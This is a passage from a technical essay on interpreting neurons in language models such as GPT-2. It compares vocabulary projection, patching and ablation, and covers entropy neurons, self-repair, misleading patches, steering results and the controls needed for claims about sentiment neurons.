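For GPT-2 small, most of these results fit one sequence. The sentiment of a single word is available from the start, at the word itself. Layers 3 to 6 probably revise it when there is a negation. Heads in layers 7 to 10 carry it to later positions, sometimes through a word such as "movie", and the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 help turn it into a choice of next word. Anand and Getzen's neurons in layers 8 and 9 are in the right place for this last step. Those in layers 6 and 7 are slightly early, though a neuron can promote a word in an earlier layer than those with the largest overall effect.

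The choice of position explains why Hatua's word test points to early layers, while the EleutherAI patches, which mattered only at the last token, point to late ones. The measure also matters, because Hatua's probe responds to any sentiment that reaches the last layer and so can't isolate the writing step.

### Conflicts that remain

Venkatesh's gap between bad and good news doesn't fit this sequence. In GPT-2 and Pythia, positive and negative sentiment are two ends of one direction, so one would expect them to act at similar depths. But a shared direction doesn't guarantee this. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotional words of either kind. If *x* is that direction and *y* is the sentiment direction, one can equally describe the same space with two separate directions:

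$$p = x + y, \qquad n = x - y$$

A model could build up positive and negative sentiment in different layers and still appear to have a single sentiment direction. Venkatesh's finding is therefore possible, but the peak needs a clear definition and the result needs to be replicated in GPT-2 before we can treat it as a real difference between positive and negative sentiment.

Researchers also disagree about how much MLP layers contribute. The GPT-2 circuit that Tigges and colleagues traced consists only of attention heads, while Nguyen and colleagues found that MLPs contribute most of the shift towards the new sentiment. One task requires the model to repeat a sentiment and the other to reverse it. Tigges and colleagues also say they focused almost entirely on heads, so they may have missed a contribution from MLPs. If heads do write most of the sentiment signal, the neurons in layers 6 to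 9 would have little influence on ordinary reviews.

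## Why can the methods disagree about the same neuron?

Two methods can give opposite results for the same neuron and both be right, because they measure different things. Word lists and direct logit attribution leave out how later layers respond to the neuron, while patching and ablation include it. This is why patching ranked the toy model's two neurons in the opposite order. The results should match when a neuron acts mainly through the words it promotes and later layers hardly respond to it.

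### A case where the methods agree

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found such a case in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with two digits above 32. The model gave the valid years 82 percentage points more probability than the invalid ones.

The researchers patched the direct path from each neuron in layer 10's MLP to the logits, using activations from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A neuron that helps pick years after 1732 would then help pick years after 1701, so the patch should make the model's answers worse. Patching most of the 3,072 neurons made almost no difference. For the neurons that mattered most, the researchers compared the patch's effect on each year's logit with the lens reading, which is the neuron's vocabulary projection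 times its activation. The two had the same pattern and differed only in size.

This agreement is not very surprising, because both measurements start from the same activation, value vector and unembedding, and patching a direct path leaves out any effects through later layers. Patching adds only the final normalisation and a comparison with the 01 sentence. The result shows that the lens's simplifications did not distort the pattern here, but it is not independent evidence that the neurons matter.

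The case also shows that we can learn little from one neuron's list. The right answers change with the start year, but a neuron's activation can only scale a fixed set of scores up or down, so no single neuron can do the task. The ten most important neurons in layer 10 can roughly do it when their contributions are added up.

The lens was a poor guide to layer 8, two layers earlier. When Hanna and colleagues projected the output of that layer's MLP onto the vocabulary, it did not favour later years at all. Patching the MLP's direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, but patching its paths through later MLPs lowered performance by 39%. For layer 10, the figures were 56% and 16% respectively. Anand and Getzen's negative-sentiment neurons are in layers 6 to 9 of a model that appears to be the same size, so much of their influence may also pass through later layers, which a word list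 can't show.

### Neurons that change confidence instead of words

A neuron can affect every prediction without promoting any word. The entropy neurons described in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* have unusually long value vectors but add nearly the same amount to every logit, which by itself barely changes the probabilities. Training penalises large weights, so such long vectors would be unlikely to persist if the neurons did nothing.

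They work through the final normalisation. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into perpendicular directions, shows how strongly each direction in the residual stream affects the logits. In GPT-2 small, roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect. The six entropy neurons that the researchers studied in the last layer write almost entirely into those directions. If *h* is the rest of the stream and *n* is what an entropy neuron adds, the logit of word *w* is:

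$$\frac{u_w \cdot (h + n)}{\sigma(h+n)} \approx \frac{u_w \cdot h}{\sigma(h+n)}$$

The neuron's contribution disappears from the numerator but still increases the divisor *σ*. This shrinks all the logits towards zero, which makes the model's predictions less confident without changing how it ranks the words.

We can see the effect in the toy model by giving its stream a third number that no unembedding vector uses and dividing the final stream by its root mean square. A new neuron, C, adds 2 to the third number.

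| Neuron C | Divisor | "bad" | "film" | "good" | Logit of "bad" minus "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0.53 | 93% | 7% | 0.1% | 6.8 |
| Active | 1.27 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 2.8 |

C's value vector gives every word a score of exactly zero, yet C cuts the logit difference by more than half. A patching search using this measure would flag C as a sentiment neuron. C would seem to suppress "bad" on a hostile review and "good" on an enthusiastic one.

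The study found entropy neurons in five model families, including Pythia and Llama 2. It also found neurons in Pythia-410M that raise or lower each word's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. "Good" is more common than "bad" in most English text, so such a neuron could also shift a sentiment score for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

### Later layers can hide a neuron's effect

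In the toy model, neuron A's total effect is larger than its direct effect. In real models, the total effect is often smaller, because later layers partly compensate for what an ablation removes. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

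For most layers, ablation usually lowered the logit of the model's top answer by less than the layer's direct effect on it, though one would expect a drop at least that large. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a component there with a direct effect of 1.0 would have an ablation effect of only about 0.3.

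In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same behaviour after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

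Many later-layer heads in several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head. Multiplying an ablation score by a fixed factor therefore can't correct for self-repair.

Some of the apparent repair is just arithmetic. Removing a helpful head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining logit grows. If *S* and *S'* are the divisors before and after the ablation, and Δ*D* is the change in the head's direct effect:

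$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

If the correct word's logit is 15 and *S/S'* is 1.02, the first term is 0.3, which alone would account for all the self-repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in real models. Setting a head to zero can distort the divisor especially badly, so they suggest either not doing this or holding the divisor fixed.

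Individual neurons make up for some of the remaining loss when a component is removed. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to the logit of "bad", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons compensated most varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

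Such an erasing neuron would be easy to mislabel because it may activate mostly on negative reviews, as a negative-sentiment neuron would, while making negative words less likely. However, the evidence for self-repair comes from ablating layers and heads, and ablating a single neuron may cause less self-repair.

### Layers that correct each other without any ablation

Recent work suggests that newer models also cancel part of their own output in normal use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's vector tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. Layers further apart showed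 no such opposition.

To test whether the next layer was reacting to the previous one, the researchers doubled the previous layer's contribution. The next layer then opposed it more strongly. They also estimated how the next layer responds to a small change in various directions. If the response to a change *d* is *λd*, the stream ends up with:

$$d + \lambda d = (1+\lambda)\,d$$

In 50 cases where the layers opposed each other, *λ* clustered around −1, where the next layer removes the change completely, and 0.5, where it amplifies the change by half. The calculation used the 50 directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly. These cover only about 15% of the variance in what it wrote, so most of the layer's output could behave differently.

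Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this directly. Whatever the cause, a neuron's word list in one of these models may include words that the next layer removes. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so it gives no reason to doubt the lists for GPT-2's sentiment neurons. But a method that works on GPT-2 may not work as well on Llama.

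### Patches that open an unused pathway

Patching can also produce an effect that the model would not normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for patches that copy only the part of an activation along one chosen direction *v*:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Here *h* is the activation in the run that receives the patch and *h'* is the activation in the other run. Their example is a tiny network that turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output is always *x*. Changing the first hidden number can't affect the output, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries information to the output.

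Suppose the receiving run has an input of 1 and the other run has an input of 3:

| Direction patched | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Halfway between the first and second | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third number, although it combines two directions that do nothing when patched separately. The first number differs between the runs, and because the patched direction is diagonal, copying that difference also changes the second number, which can affect the output but never does in normal use.

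Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so neuron activity can change along at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to find a direction in layer 8's MLP that seemed to record the order of the names in sentences about John and Mary. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP strengthened the preference by 8%, so the layer did not normally carry this information to the output.

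Directions in the residual stream kept much more of their effect after the part that doesn't affect the output was removed. The best one, just after layer 8, reduced the preference by 141%, so the model on average favoured the wrong name. Without that part, it still reduced the preference by 128%.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues disputed in 2024 that the misleading patches are illusions. They argued that the definition also excludes explanations most people would find reasonable, and that the practical examples result from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The tiny network leaves room for this objection because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, one can rotate its hidden numbers so that the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal. They argue that in a real model this would require mixing the activations of separate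 components. Comparing a patch with one on the whole layer is a useful check even if the dispute isn't settled, and it takes little compute.

That comparison is also useful for single neurons, where no optimiser is involved. Suppose two neurons in the same layer activate equally on negative text, and one promotes "bad" exactly as much as the other suppresses it. The layer then has no net effect on the logit for "bad", but patching either neuron alone would change that logit.

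### Finding a behaviour and changing it

The place where patching locates a behaviour may not be the best place to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the results of causal tracing, the patching method that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, did not predict which MLP layer was best to edit to change a fact.

Makelov and colleagues show that the usual editing method, which makes a very simple change to one weight matrix, has nearly the same effect as patching along one direction. An edit can therefore work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, even if the layer never stored the fact. Anand and Getzen's amplification test may likewise have changed sentiment through layers where GPT-2 doesn't normally produce it.

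Success in one model also doesn't reliably predict success in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods for steering a model's output, one built on the logit lens and two on patching. The lens-based method, DoLa, favours words whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one. On a test of truthful answers, it improved accuracy in two of ten models, made no difference in five and reduced it in three. The largest gain was from 26% to 32%, in the original Llama 7B, and the largest loss from 44% to 39%, in Qwen 2 72B. In the models plotted, the lens probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with earlier ones did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

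The patching-based methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector adds up the average outputs of the attention heads that patching ranks highest for a task, such as giving a word's opposite. A task vector is a copy of the residual stream from a prompt that contains examples. The researchers tested these on up to 36 models and 11 tasks, and compared the accuracy with what each model achieved when it saw five examples. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that reached each level:

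| Method | Half of five-example accuracy | 90% of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are best cases, because Da Silva and colleagues counted the best result over all layers. They found no clear pattern in model design that could explain the spread. In some cases the task was also less localised than the method assumes. For naming capital cities, the function vector in Mistral 7B worked only when it was built from the outputs of at least 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. None of these methods targets single neurons, but the results give little reason to expect that a neuron-level result from one GPT-2 model will hold in others.

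### The controls that a claim needs

Each of these problems suggests a way to check a claim about a concept-promoting neuron. The most basic check, which Anand and Getzen's test lacks, is to compare the chosen neurons with random ones matched for layer, length of value vector and size of the change to the stream. Without this comparison, normalisation alone could explain a result, because raising the activity of any ten neurons far enough will lengthen the stream and so shrink all the logits.

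Researchers should also test both amplification and ablation, because what a neuron can do may differ widely from what it normally does. For example, the toxicity neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity after training. If a neuron has a large direct effect but ablating it changes little, researchers can repeat the ablation while holding the later layers and the final divisor fixed. An effect that appears only then suggests that the later layers or the divisor were compensating for the ablation.

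Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related ambiguity that path patching can resolve. One neuron might affect the output only through a second neuron, or it might affect the output directly while the second neuron boosts or cancels its signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but the direct path has an effect only in the latter.

The result also depends on the size of the intervention, so it is better to test several sizes than one. If everything after the neuron is held fixed, the logit difference should change linearly with the neuron's activation. When later layers can react, any departure from that line measures their response. The tested activations should start within the neuron's normal range. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer corrects a change less well once the previous layer's contribution is more than twice its normal size. They suggest this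 may be why some steering methods need activations up to ten times a feature's natural maximum. An effect that appears only at such strengths is weak evidence of what the neuron does in ordinary text.

Large interventions can also make the effects of targeted changes harder to distinguish from those of random ones. In Oskin's rotation experiment, the gap between targeted and random rotations narrowed at 40 degrees because a rotation that large harms the model whatever its direction.

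A sentiment neuron should affect sentiment more than it affects other things. To check this, one can run the test on both positive and negative texts and measure unrelated pairs of words, such as "Monday" and "Friday", alongside "bad" and "good". A negative-sentiment neuron would raise "bad" relative to "good" in both kinds of text and have little effect on the days of the week, whereas an entropy neuron would shrink the gap between the words in every pair.

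Fluency needs a separate check, usually perplexity. But perplexity changes both when the intervention damages the text and when a neuron only makes the model less confident. Recording how often the most likely word changes helps to tell these cases apart, since entropy neurons rarely change it. Reading a sample of the generated text also helps.

The final test should use prompts that played no part in choosing the neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow sets of prompts for finding components and broad ones for confirming their role. In the greater-than study, Hanna and colleagues tried the components they had found on new kinds of prompt and got two results that the original sentences would not have shown. On lists of increasing years, the components recovered only 68% of the model's performance, and reaching 90% required another MLP and two more heads. On sentences that gave the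 end year first and asked for the start year, GPT-2 used the same components but wrongly predicted a later year.

The table below matches five claims about a neuron or layer with the methods that can support them, assuming the experiment includes the relevant controls.

| Claim | Method that can support it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable at this layer | A linear probe tested on new texts, or the logit lens if the concept's words rise only on relevant texts | Whether the model uses the information |
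| The neuron writes towards the concept | Vocabulary projection, plus the sign and size of the activation on real text | Whether later layers keep, amplify or cancel what it adds |
| The neuron's activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour | Patching its activation from a text that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't | Whether the model normally depends on it, and what activates it |
| The neuron is necessary for the behaviour | Patching in the opposite direction, or ablation | Whether a small effect means that the neuron is unimportant or that other components compensate |
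| The neuron explains a change after training | Patching between the two versions of the model on the same text, with fresh values at every token | Whether training changed this neuron's weights or the input it receives from earlier layers |
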